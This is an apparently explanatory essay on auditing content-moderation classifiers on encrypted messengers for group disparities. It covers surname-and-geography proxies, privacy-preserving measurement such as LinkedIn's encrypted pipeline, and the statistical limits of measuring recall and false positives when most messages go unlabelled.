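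## Finding group membership without keeping a record of it

The calculations so far assume that an auditor knows which group each message or account belongs to. The provider of an encrypted messenger usually doesn't know this, and many users would rather it never found out. A list of users by religion or ethnicity would be dangerous if it leaked or if a government demanded it. The auditor therefore needs a way to get totals for each group without anyone keeping such a list.

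### Asking people, reading their settings or guessing

Asking people directly is the simplest method, and it lets them describe themselves, but few may answer. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey that asks its American members for their race and ethnicity. About 6% have answered, and they differ systematically from the rest, as Osoba, He and colleagues report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). LinkedIn tried to correct for this difference statistically. The corrected figures showed the right direction of a disparity but did not reliably show its size.

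The people whose answers matter most to an audit may be the least willing to give them. *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, cites research which found that when the American census form asked about citizenship, respondents skipped more questions and were less likely to report that members of their household were Hispanic. A survey of a messenger's current users would also miss everyone the provider has already banned, so the provider would have to ask people before the classifier acts on them. Apple does something like this when users set up identity documents in its Wallet app. It asks whether it may use their data to test for bias, lets them withdraw at any time, and uses the data for only 90 days.

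An auditor can group messages by language or region without asking users anything. A phone stores its menu language, it can detect the language of a message, and its number starts with a country code. To compare Turkish messages with German ones, the auditor needs only the detected language. Settings are a poor guide to ethnicity, however. A speaker of African-American English and a white neighbour probably both have phones set to American English, so an audit by language setting would merge two groups that hate-speech models are known to treat differently. Menu language can also differ from message language, since many people keep their phone in English and write to their family in another language.

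The remaining option is a proxy, an observable trait from which an auditor can estimate group membership. US law generally bars car lenders and other non-mortgage lenders from collecting data on race, but regulators still have to check these lenders for discrimination, so they have relied on proxies for years. The regulator in charge, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explained its method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

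### How BISG works

BISG combines two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people who share a surname, and the other shows where the members of each racial group live. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is:

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / [the sum of the same product over all groups]

Pr(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group *r*. Pr(g | r) is the share of all members of group *r* who live in that area.

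Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain surname are White, 25% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. One of them lives in a postal area that is home to 2 of every 100,000 White Americans, 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 10 of every 100,000 Hispanic Americans. (These numbers are invented.)

| Group | Share of surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
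| White | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 | 20% |
| Black | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | 72% |
| Hispanic | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 7% |

The surname alone suggests a White person, but the address makes it more likely that the person is Black.

The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent within each group, meaning that Black people with this surname are spread across the country in the same way as other Black people. This is often untrue because families and immigrant communities cluster. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a remedy by Greengard and Gelman, who take the joint frequencies of surnames and places from state voter files instead of multiplying two separate tables.

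The CFPB used BISG in a case over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. The case was controversial, partly because tests on mortgage data, where applicants do state their race, suggested that BISG exaggerated disparities.

### Why a probability is a bad substitute for membership

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. *Thresholding* assigns a person to a group if the probability is high enough and otherwise leaves them out. *Weighting* counts each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities, so the person in the example counts as 0.72 of a Black user and 0.20 of a White one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) works out how far each method's estimate is from the true disparity.

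A hypothetical messaging service has 10,000 accounts in each of two areas, and each account holder belongs to group E or group F. The service's classifier mislabels messages in group F's dialect, so in both areas the provider wrongly bans 3% of F's accounts but only 1% of E's.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in group E | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Accounts in group F | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Wrong bans, group E | 70 | 30 |
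| Wrong bans, group F | 90 | 210 |
| All wrong bans | 160 | 240 |

The auditor knows the bottom row and, from the census, each area's group make-up, but not which group any single account belongs to. Weighting counts each wrong ban in Area 1 as 0.7 for E and 0.3 for F, and reverses the weights in Area 2. This gives an estimated 184 wrong bans per 10,000 accounts for group E and 216 for group F. The estimated gap is 0.32 percentage points, less than a sixth of the true 2 points. Thresholding treats everyone in Area 1 as E and everyone in Area 2 as F, which gives a gap of 0.8 points.

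Weighting fails because it splits the bans in each area according to population, as if E and F accounts in the same area ran the same risk. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the error in a group's estimated rate is:

estimate − truth = −(average covariance of membership and outcome within a cell) / (group's share of the population)

A cell contains everyone with the same proxy values, here everyone in the same area. The covariance measures how much more often group membership and a wrongful ban occur together than they would by chance. In Area 1, 0.9% of accounts belong to F and are wrongly banned. Group F makes up 30% of the area and 1.6% of all accounts there are wrongly banned, so if the two were unrelated, the figure would be 0.48%. The difference is 0.42 points, the same as in Area 2. Dividing it by F's share of the total population, which is half, gives an error of 0.84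 points, so F's estimated wrongful ban rate is 2.16% instead of 3%.

If people in the same cell face the same risk, the covariance is zero and weighting gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that approves everyone in a rich area, where 70% of people belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor area, where 30% do. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for everyone else. Weighting would give these rates, but thresholding gives 100% and 0% because it assigns everyone in an area to that area's larger group.

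They then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' stated race. They estimated race from the neighbourhood alone, because the data contained no surnames. Thresholding exaggerated the gap in approval rates between white and black or Hispanic applicants, and a stricter threshold made this worse. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applications without an assigned race from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting made the gap too small, because most people lived in neighbourhoods where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their black or Hispanic neighbours.

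Thresholding can err in either direction, while weighting tends to hide a disparity if members of the disadvantaged group also do worse than neighbours with the same surname. An auditor of a content classifier most needs to detect this case. A decision based only on surname and place would treat those neighbours alike, but a content classifier reacts to what people write, which can differ greatly between them.

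### Bounds in place of an estimate

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor who has outcomes in one dataset and group membership in another, with only the proxy in common. They prove that, unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome, several different disparities fit both datasets equally well, however large the datasets are. An auditor who publishes a single figure has therefore added an assumption, usually that neighbours are treated alike regardless of group.

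Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range of disparities that the data allow. If a share *p* of a cell belongs to a group and a share *f* of the cell has been banned, the share that is both must lie between:

max(0, p + f − 1) and min(p, f)

The upper limit holds because the overlap can't be larger than either part. The lower limit is above zero only if the two parts are too big to fit into the cell without overlapping. Adding up the limits over all cells gives the lowest and highest possible rates for each group.

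In the invented messenger, 30% of the accounts in Area 1 belong to F and 1.6% of the area's accounts are wrongly banned, so F could have any number of the 160 wrongful bans, from none to all. The same is true of the 240 in Area 2. Each group's overall rate of wrongful bans could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 4%. F is 4 points worse off than E if it has all the bans and 4 points better off if it has none. The true gap of 2 points lies within this range, but the auditor can't tell from the range which group is worse off.

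When outcomes are rare, the lower limit on a group's rate is almost always zero. In Area 1, it would be above zero only if the group made up more than 98.4% of the area. The range looks narrow in percentage points because bans are rare, but the ratio between the groups' rates, which is often the better measure for rare events, could have any value.

Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges even for common outcomes. When they studied mortgage approvals using county and income as proxies, every range included both the true disparity and zero, so they could not rule out that there was no disparity. They had more success with a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, because the proxies were genetic variants strongly linked to both race and dose. Those ranges showed that the formula was less likely to correctly recommend a high dose for Asian patients than for others. Most messaging services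 would not have a proxy that strong, and most should not want one.

An auditor can narrow the range by adding assumptions, for instance that approval rates change only gradually with income within each racial group. In the mortgage data, this narrowed the range for income but left the gap between white and black applicants very uncertain. The bounds are still useful for checking whether a proxy estimate is reported more precisely than the data allow.

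### LinkedIn's system, step by step

LinkedIn uses the weighting method in a working system that measures whether its AI treats racial groups equally. The system's measurements have the bias just described, but two parties can combine group data with outcomes without either seeing both for an identifiable person.

Both parties are teams inside LinkedIn. The product team has a list of member IDs with a test result for each, such as whether a model wrongly flagged that member. The responsible AI team has the data on race.

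#### Preparing the data on race

The responsible AI team starts with the 6% of members who answered the survey and alters some of their answers at random, using a 1965 survey technique called randomised response. With six categories, the program keeps a true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5), and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more replacements and stronger protection.

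LinkedIn uses an epsilon of 4.5, so e^ε is about 90. The program keeps 94.7% of the answers and replaces 5.3%. This counts as local differential privacy because each device or record gets its own noise before anyone combines the data. The protection is weak by itself, since a member who answered "Black" is about 90 times as likely as one who answered "White" to have a record marked "Black" after the noise is added. Osoba and colleagues concede that the epsilon is high and rely on encryption and prompt deletion for most of the protection. Even with this little noise, in a category with 1% of the respondents, false entries from the other categories would slightly outnumber the true ones that remain.

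The team then calculates BISG probabilities from surnames and postal areas and combines them with the altered survey answers. If a probability is above 0.825, the program lowers it by a small random amount and adjusts the others to match. Without this step, anyone who saw a probability close to 100% could tell that the record came from the survey.

#### Matching the two tables

The teams must match their tables by member ID without showing each other the IDs. They use encryption in which the order of the keys makes no difference. In simplified form, the program turns each ID into a number *h*, and each team encrypts *h* by raising it to its own secret power, *a* or *b*. Raising *h* to the power *a* and then *b* gives the same result as raising it to *b* and then *a*.

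1. The responsible AI team encrypts its IDs with its secret power and the probabilities with an ordinary key. It sends both to the product team and deletes the original table.
2. The product team encrypts these IDs a second time with its own power, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team also encrypts its own IDs and test results and sends them over.
4. The responsible AI team encrypts the product team's IDs a second time. A member who is in both tables now has the same doubly encrypted ID in each, so the team can match the rows. It then deletes the IDs.
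5. The responsible AI team decrypts the probabilities.

The team now has rows without names, each with six readable probabilities and an encrypted test result. Deleting the original table in the first step matters because the team could otherwise recognise some members by their unusual sets of probabilities, although it still couldn't read their test results.

#### Adding and dividing

The test results are encrypted with an additive homomorphic scheme, which lets the team add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known constants without decrypting them. For each racial group, the team multiplies every encrypted result by that member's probability of belonging to the group and adds up the products. It does the same with a column of encrypted 1s, which gives the total weight of the group. It can't divide encrypted numbers, so it sends both totals to the product team, which decrypts them and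 divides the first by the second.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.72, 0.10 and 0.05 of being Black, and a model wrongly flagged the first and third. The encryption handles only whole numbers, so the program multiplies the probabilities by 100. The weighted number of wrong flags is 72 + 5 = 77, and the total weight is 72 + 10 + 5 = 87. To hide these totals, the responsible AI team multiplies both by the same random number, say 13, and sends 1,001 and 1,131. The product team divides the first by the second and gets 88.5%, the same result as dividing 77 by 87.

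This mask hides less than Osoba and colleagues suggest. The greatest common divisor of 1,001 and 1,131 is 13, so a product team could easily recover 77 and 87 by dividing both by it. This works whenever the two original totals have no common factor greater than 1. With many members in the table, the team still learns only totals, so the harm is small, but a designer who needs to keep group sizes secret should not depend on this mask.

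#### Deciding whether a gap is real

Standard significance tests involve squares and square roots, which can't be computed under this encryption, so LinkedIn uses the bootstrap, which needs only sums and ratios. The responsible AI team draws rows at random from the matched table, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the table. It calculates the totals for this sample, then repeats both steps 1,000 times. The product team decrypts the totals, divides them to get the ratios, sorts the ratios for each group, and takes the range that contains the middle 95%.

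LinkedIn reports a disparity only if at least two groups have ranges that don't overlap. This is stricter than an ordinary test at the same confidence level. For example, if one group's rate were between 9% and 11% and another's between 10.5% and 12.5%, the ranges would overlap, but with independent samples the difference would normally count as significant. The ranges account for sampling error but not for errors in the BISG estimates.

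To check the encrypted arithmetic, Osoba and colleagues ran the whole process on artificial data with known answers, using 40,000 ranked lists. The results were correct to within 0.0003. This confirms the arithmetic but does not measure the proxy bias, because the researchers made the race probabilities independent of the outcomes.

### What LinkedIn measured

In one of two measurements of live systems, Osoba and colleagues tested a system that ranks members. They compared members in neighbouring places to see whether the lower-ranked one later turned out to be more relevant, and whether this depended on race. To have enough pairs to compare, LinkedIn merged the six categories into two, one for Black, Hispanic and Native American members and one for everyone else. It found no significant sign of unjustified ranking in the top six places.

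In the other measurement, LinkedIn tested whether a system that recommends items to members gave equally good recommendations to viewers of all races. It used NDCG, which compares a ranked list with the best possible order. The 96% confidence intervals for all six groups overlapped, so LinkedIn again classed the bias as low.

However, every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data, which can only happen if the people in the audit aren't representative of the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is geography, because LinkedIn had to exclude members outside the United States, since BISG doesn't work there, and residents of some American states with stricter privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still hold for the members who remained, but not necessarily for those who were excluded.

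A finding of "no significant disparity" is also weaker evidence here than it sounds, because many people have surnames and addresses that fit several groups. They count almost equally toward each group's average, which brings the averages closer together. LinkedIn hasn't adjusted BISG to its own membership and could check the estimates only against the 6% who answered the survey. In that check, adding first names made no meaningful difference. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups.

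Neither measurement concerned false positives, although LinkedIn has a metric for them. It divides the number of wrongly flagged members by *all* members of the group, whereas a false positive rate divides by only those who did nothing wrong. The difference is small when violations are rare, as in the running example, but violations may be common among accounts that other users have reported. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reported accounts in one group broke the rules, and 500 of 1,000 in another, and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of the innocent accounts in both. LinkedIn's formula gives 4.5% and 2.5%, a disparity, even though the false positive rate is 5% in both groups. The product team could easily fix this by entering a 0 in the column of encrypted 1s for every account that broke the rules. Osoba and colleagues already use the correct denominator in a metric that they have designed but not yet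 deployed.

(The paper does give false positive rates of 0.121% for White and 0.126% for Black members, but for a hypothetical model.)

### What carries over to an encrypted messenger

The method works fairly well for decisions about accounts. A provider knows which accounts it has banned, restricted or warned, even if it has never read a message, so it could take the product team's role with a table of account IDs and bans. The result would be a ban rate for each group. If it also recorded which bans it reversed on appeal, it could compare those too, though the comparison would leave out people who don't appeal.

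LinkedIn's method can't be used as is for flags on individual messages. Its encryption can't compare two numbers, so the product team has to check each score against the threshold, and each prediction against the truth, before encrypting the results. The team therefore sees every outcome unencrypted. On an encrypted messenger, the classifier's output is on the user's phone, and a provider that collected it in a table would know who had sent flagged messages, which is the disclosure that critics of client-side scanning object to. The phones would have to encrypt their own counts, using a protocol that adds them up without revealing any single count.

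BISG is even harder to transfer. It needs a surname and an address, while a messenger may have only a phone number and a display name the user chose. It also needs census tables of surnames and places by race, which limits it to countries that publish them. Osoba and colleagues doubt that their method would work in the EU in the near future, because European countries don't agree on the relevant categories. Roma descent, religion and migration status matter to different degrees in different places. An audit of missed abuse would also need to know the group of the recipient or of the person a message insults, which can't be inferred from the sender's account.

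The separation between the teams also has limits, because both work for the same company, which has its members' surnames and locations and could run BISG on them at any time. The encryption prevents casual access and keeps the estimates from accumulating in a database. Users who distrust the company as a whole would need an outside party.

### Splitting the secret with someone outside

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, designed an audit that involves a regulator and uses people's own answers in place of a proxy. The user's device splits the answer into two numbers that mean nothing separately. Suppose the answer is 1 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The device picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the regulator. It sends 1 − 37, which wraps around to 64, to the company. Each number alone could belong to any answer, but together they make 101, which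 wraps around to 1. (The real system wraps around at 2^64.)

The company and the regulator then use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Kilbertus and colleagues describe how to test whether a model meets a fairness rule, how to train one that does, and how to let a user challenge a decision by checking that it came from the certified model. The regulator never sees the model, and only the user sees the sensitive answer. These protections hold only if the company and the regulator follow the protocol and don't secretly pool their numbers.

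Because the calculation uses true membership, the proxy bias disappears, but people can still lie or decline to answer. In the basic version of the test, users also send the regulator their non-sensitive data in readable form, which for a loan model might be income and employment history. A content classifier would need the messages themselves, so an encrypted service can't use this version. Kilbertus and colleagues say that the protocol can keep these data secret too, with about twice the computation. Their fairness rule compares rates of favourable decisions, the equivalent of flag rates, but they expect similar methods to work for recall and error rates.

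Meta and Airbnb have also brought in outsiders, according to Osoba and colleagues. Meta works with external facilitators and uses BISG to measure whether it delivers adverts fairly, adding noise to the totals. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often. A third party estimates the guests' race, and an outside facilitator handles the calculation. Airbnb protects the data with *k*-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least *k* − 1 others, and with a related rule that requires some variety of sensitive values within each group of matching records. Unlike differential privacy, these rules give no general guarantee against someone who already knows a lot about a person.

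LinkedIn alters the survey answers before combining them with other data, but respondents still have to trust the audit team with the originals. Meta adds noise at the end, which requires trusting someone with the exact totals, but the published figures need less noise for a given epsilon.

### Would people share their data?

A system like *Blind Justice* depends on people's willingness to answer. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, asked 833 job seekers in Europe about audits of automated hiring and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants read a short explanation of how such audits work, then made five choices, each between two hypothetical designs or neither. The designs differed in seven respects, including payment, where the data would be stored and what kind of fairness the audit would measure. Participants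 also ranked these features directly and rated the options.

When they ranked the features, they put the method of privacy protection first and payment last, but payment had the most influence when they chose between designs, with 23.6% of the total weight. The place of storage had 20.3%, the fairness goal 19.2%, and privacy protection 15.1%.

Some of the ratings are relevant to designing an audit for a messenger. Anonymous and encrypted data scored 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means "most acceptable". Splitting the data so that no single party had all of it raised the score to 86. Research centres scored 77 as a place to store the data, and commercial companies scored 57. Auditing agencies and regulators scored 74 as the body running the audit, while the companies that build the hiring systems scored 64. People were also more willing to share demographic data together with their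 qualifications and hiring outcomes than to share demographic data alone, perhaps because they thought the larger set would be more useful.

Non-white participants found designs with only basic protection more acceptable than white participants did, with average scores of 80 and 74. This difference is encouraging for an audit that needs enough data from minorities, but it could also mean that the people with the most to gain from an audit will accept the weakest protection.

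These scores are averages of ratings, so a score of 86 doesn't mean that 86% of people would take part. Nobody in the study handed over data for a real audit. The participants came from a paid survey panel, had to pass a comprehension check, and were thinking about jobs. LinkedIn's 6% comes from a different country and a different request, but it measures what people did, which is a reason to lower any forecast based on ratings. Participation might be even lower in an audit of abusive messages, because users have to believe that the company that decides whom to ban won't use their answers against them.

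### Private statistics about the wrong categories

An audit has to sort people into categories even if it keeps their data completely secret, and Partnership on AI warns that privacy techniques don't make those categories right. An audit that recognises only men and women puts people who are neither into one of the two, which reinforces the idea that there are only two. Someone may be put in the wrong category even though a suitable one exists, or may have no suitable category. Their results are then averaged into another group's, which hides how the classifier treats them.

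Partnership on AI recommends that organisations ask affected communities which categories to use, and that people whose traits a program has inferred should be able to state their own identity or check the inference. Letting people check an inference is hard if the organisation deletes everything. LinkedIn's members can answer the survey, but the company never stores their BISG estimates. This prevents misuse of the estimates, but it also means that members can't inspect them to find and correct errors.

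Partnership on AI suggests that where gay sex is a crime, people may be more willing to state their sexual orientation if the answer stays on their phone and nobody can trace the published result back to them. This privacy could also let an auditor offer categories that no government form contains. Such categories work only with self-reports, because a proxy can't estimate a category that is missing from the tables it uses.

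LinkedIn's six categories come from a 1997 US federal standard that counts people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as White. The government added a separate category for them in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Until the census tables include it, an audit based on them would count wrong flags against Arab Americans in the White total. These errors would be hard to notice among so many other White users, and they would slightly narrow the gap between White users and any group with a higher error rate.

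## Finding out which messages broke the rules when nobody can read them

An auditor who knows the group behind each message still needs to know which messages broke the rules. On an encrypted service, outsiders can judge only the messages disclosed to them. A recipient may report a message, a user may donate it to researchers, or the app may send it to a moderator because the classifier flagged it. All other messages stay unlabelled, and they are likely to differ from the disclosed ones.

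Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it while advising a company that made small loans. The company wanted to compare a program's decisions with those of its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. If the officer had refused a loan that the program would have approved, there was no repayment record. The company could therefore test a stricter policy than its own, but not a more lenient one.

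A messaging provider with labels for its flagged messages can likewise work out what a higher threshold would do, because it knows which of the flags it would lose are correct. It can't do this for a lower threshold. If lowering the threshold would flag another 5,000 messages, anywhere from none to all of them could be violations. As D'Amour explains, without further assumptions the data give only a range, which widens with the number of cases whose outcome nobody has seen.

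Doctors have the same problem when they perform biopsies mainly on patients with abnormal scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But at the same rates, all 100 patients with abnormal scans would have about 67 cancers between them, and all 400 with normal scans would have about 50. The scan's recall is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

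This correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the ones who had a biopsy are typical of the rest. If doctors also chose patients because they looked ill, and didn't record that reason, the correction fails. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls such labels "missing not at random" and considers it infeasible to adjust for a factor that nobody recorded. Disclosed messages usually have the same problem. Whether someone reports an insult may depend on who sent it and what else is in the chat, and the provider sees neither.

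According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), selectively labelled data can't determine any disparity that depends on the true outcome unless the researcher adds assumptions. Such disparities include gaps in false positive rates and recall, though in practice false positive rates are much easier to estimate because violations are rare.

### Why wrong flags are easier to measure than misses

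A group's FPR is roughly its flag rate, *f*, times (1 − precision). Dividing by the share of messages that are harmless makes this exact:

FPR = f × (1 − precision) / (1 − p)

In group A of the running example, the flag rate is 1% and precision is 80%, so false flags, the top of the fraction, make up 0.2% of the group's messages. Only the base rate *p* is unknown. It must be at least 0.8%, because correct flags make up that share of messages. The FPR would be 0.202% at a base rate of 0.8% and only 0.211% at 5%. The auditor therefore knows the FPR almost exactly without anyone having read an unflagged message.

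For group B, base rates from 1.6% (the minimum) to 5% give an FPR between 0.407% and 0.421%. Even if the two groups' base rates were at opposite ends of their ranges, group B's FPR would be between 1.93 and 2.09 times group A's. Labels for flagged messages are therefore enough to show that a harmless message from group B is about twice as likely to be flagged as one from group A.

Recall also depends on *m*, the share of unflagged messages that break the rule:

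recall = f × precision / [f × precision + (1 − f) × m]

Group A's flags and their labels are equally consistent with all of these values:

| Share of unflagged messages that break the rule | Missed violations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 89% |
| 0.2% (the true figure) | 2,000 | 80% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 62% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 45% |

A few thousand extra misses matter this much because group A sends only about 10,000 violating messages.

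To estimate recall, someone has to read unflagged messages. Suppose users in group A let reviewers read a random sample of 10,000. About 20 would break the rule, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Another sample could contain 11 or 29, which would put recall at 88% or 74%. With a second sample of the same size from group B, chance alone could produce a gap in recall of nearly 9 percentage points. Reviewers would have to read 20,000 private messages, almost all of them harmless, to make even this rough comparison.

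Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example, the corrected recall would have been 77% if the biopsies had found two missed cancers and 87% if they had found one. They also recalculated the recall from a published study of a cervical cancer test. The study had found no missed cases among its 435 participants and reported a corrected recall of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

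Reviewers could concentrate on messages that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be more common, but this may not help much. Suppose that 10,000 of group A's unflagged messages fall in this band and include half of the 2,000 misses. If reviewers read 5,000 messages from the band and 5,000 from the other 980,000, they would find about 500 violations in the band and only about five elsewhere. Each of those five would represent 196 missed messages, so the estimate of total misses would be about as uncertain as one from 10,000 messages chosen at random. Reading 1,000 from the band and 9,000 from the rest would reduce the uncertainty by about a quarter.

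### Calibration where nobody has labels

To check calibration, an auditor needs labels for messages at every score. If the threshold is 0.7 and only flagged messages are labeled, the auditor can check whether 80% of messages scored 0.8 break the rule in each group, but not whether 30% of messages scored 0.3 do. The violations that the classifier misses are all below the threshold. If messages scored 0.3 break the rule 30% of the time in one language and 60% in another, the classifier is underestimating abuse in the second language, and the auditor can't detect this from flagged messages alone.

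User reports supply labels for some messages below the threshold, but too few to determine what share of those messages broke the rules. Suppose a group sent 1,000 messages with a score of 0.3, recipients reported 100 of them, and moderators found that 90 of those broke the rules and 10 did not. The other 900 are unlabeled, so between 90 and 990 of the 1,000 messages broke the rules, or 9% to 99%.

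Analysts can fill such gaps with reject inference, which trains a model on the labelled cases and uses its predictions as labels for the rest. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* adapts the method to fairness. The method works if unlabelled cases resemble labelled ones with the same recorded features. The most convenient predictions for an auditor are the classifier's own scores, but using them would assume that those scores are calibrated, which is what the auditor wants to test.

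### Where the labels could come from

An encrypted service has four possible sources of labels:

| Source | Messages with labels | What an auditor can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged messages | A sample of the flags | Precision, FPR to a close approximation, and calibration above the threshold |
| Reports from recipients | Those that someone chose to report | A minimum number of misses, and recall for reported abuse |
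| Users' judgements on their own phones | Potentially any message | Every measure, if users judge accurately |
| Donated conversations | Everything in the donated chats that reviewers read | Every measure, but only for those chats |

#### Reviewing flags

The best labels for measuring precision come from a random sample of flagged messages, but collecting one without asking users means disclosing private messages. An app could instead send a flagged message for review only if the sender appeals, but people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 messages in each of two groups, and 80% of the flags are correct in both. If 40% of the wrongly flagged senders in group A appealed and 10% of the correctly flagged ones did, moderators would see 800 wrong flags and 800 correct ones, and precision would look like 50%. If only 20% of the wrongly flagged senders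 in group B appealed, and still 10% of the correctly flagged ones, precision there would look like 67%. The audit would show a gap that doesn't exist, and the classifier would appear more precise for the group that appeals less.

Moderators also need to know whether they are judging the material or the account holder. Vera Wilde's article *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2026) describes how prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024, in cases where criminals had hijacked social media accounts to post child abuse material. The material was correctly flagged by automated systems, but the account holders had done nothing wrong. An audit of images would count these flags as correct, while an audit of accounts would count them as wrong.

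#### Reports from recipients

User reports can identify abuse that the classifier missed, but people report some abuse more readily than others. For *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I've Sent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 users of encrypted services and showed them hypothetical cases of harassment. Participants tended to report abuse in group chats but not in direct messages. One said she could delete an abusive photo from a direct chat herself, but other people in a group would still see it, so there she had to take the risk of reporting it.

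That risk is greater for some groups than for others. Another participant pointed out that if someone reported homophobia, a platform could infer that they were probably gay. WhatsApp sends moderators the last five messages of a reported conversation, which may contain the victim's own secrets. Participants were more willing to share context if they believed that moderators couldn't identify them. Sixteen interviews, mostly with people who had never experienced serious harassment on these services, can't show how common such behaviour is. But Wang and colleagues also cite a survey in which 47% of people who had experienced harassment had not reported it, and another in which 46% of harassed Americans knew their harasser. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* that many victims prefer to block or mute the person. On Signal, even a report gives the auditor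 no label, because moderators don't receive the message.

A report becomes a useful label only after a moderator has confirmed it, since people sometimes organise mass reports to silence someone they dislike. Message franking can prove that a reported message is genuine, but not that it breaks a rule.

Counting confirmed reports can be badly misleading when groups report missed messages at different rates. Suppose two groups of recipients, G and H, each receive 10,000 abusive messages, and the classifier misses 2,000 of those sent to G and 4,000 of those sent to H. If people in G report 40% of the missed messages and people in H report 20%, each group submits 800 reports, and the counts hide the difference in misses. If the classifier had missed 2,000 in both groups, the same reporting rates would have produced 800 reports from G and 400 from H, and H would have looked better protected than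 G even though the classifier missed the same number in each.

If flagged messages still reach the recipient, perhaps with a warning, the auditor can estimate recall more accurately by calculating the share of confirmed reports that the classifier had flagged. With the original numbers, people in G would report 4,000 messages, of which the classifier had flagged 3,200, or 80%. People in H would report 2,000, of which it had flagged 1,200, or 60%. Both figures equal the true recall, even though people in G report twice as readily as people in H.

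This works only if people are equally likely to report the abuse the classifier catches and the abuse it misses, which may not be the case. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial classifiers miss more implied hate than open hate, and one of the 2023 interviewees noted that mockery is harder to prove because it can look harmless out of context. A warning on a flagged message might also prompt people to report it. If people in H reported 30% of the flagged messages and 10% of the missed ones, the classifier's recall for H would appear to be 82%, slightly better than for G.

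#### Correcting for people who don't report

Duplicate reports can be used to measure how readily people report problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) did this with problems that residents reported to New York City's parks department. Once an incident has been reported, the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that place report, without a count of the incidents that nobody reported. The method assumes that one report doesn't make another more or less likely, so the researchers removed repeat reports with matching phone numbers, email addresses or names. They also had to leave out incidents that the city hadn't inspected.

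A messaging service could try this in group chats, where several members may report the same message. The method can't work in direct chats, where Wang and colleagues' participants were least inclined to report, because each message has only one recipient.

Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, take another approach. They start from the fact that a rare condition and an underreported one can look identical in the data. An auditor therefore can't recover the true base rate from reports without strong assumptions, but may be able to recover the *ratio* between two groups' base rates. Their method makes three assumptions:

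- Every confirmed report is correct.
- Within each group, all violations are equally likely to be reported.
- A message with given features is equally likely to be a violation in either group.

Suppose that recipients in group G report 8% of messages containing a word from a list of insults and 0.2% of other messages, while the figures for group H are 4% and 0.1%. The rates in G are twice as high for both kinds of message. Since the third assumption rules out a difference in the messages themselves, people in G must report twice as readily as people in H. Now suppose that 1% of the messages to G contain a listed insult, but 3% of those to H do. The overall report rates are then 0.278% for G and 0.217% for H. Doubling H's rate to correct for the difference in reporting gives 0.434%, so H receives about 1.6 times as much abuse as G, even though G reports more of its messages. The actual base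 rates are still unknown, because this method only gives the ratio between the groups.

The ratio of base rates is enough to compare the two groups' recall. Recall equals f × precision / p, so the ratio of their recalls is the ratio of their correct flags per message divided by the ratio of their base rates. In the running example, both ratios are two to one, so the auditor could conclude that recall is equal without knowing that it is 80%.

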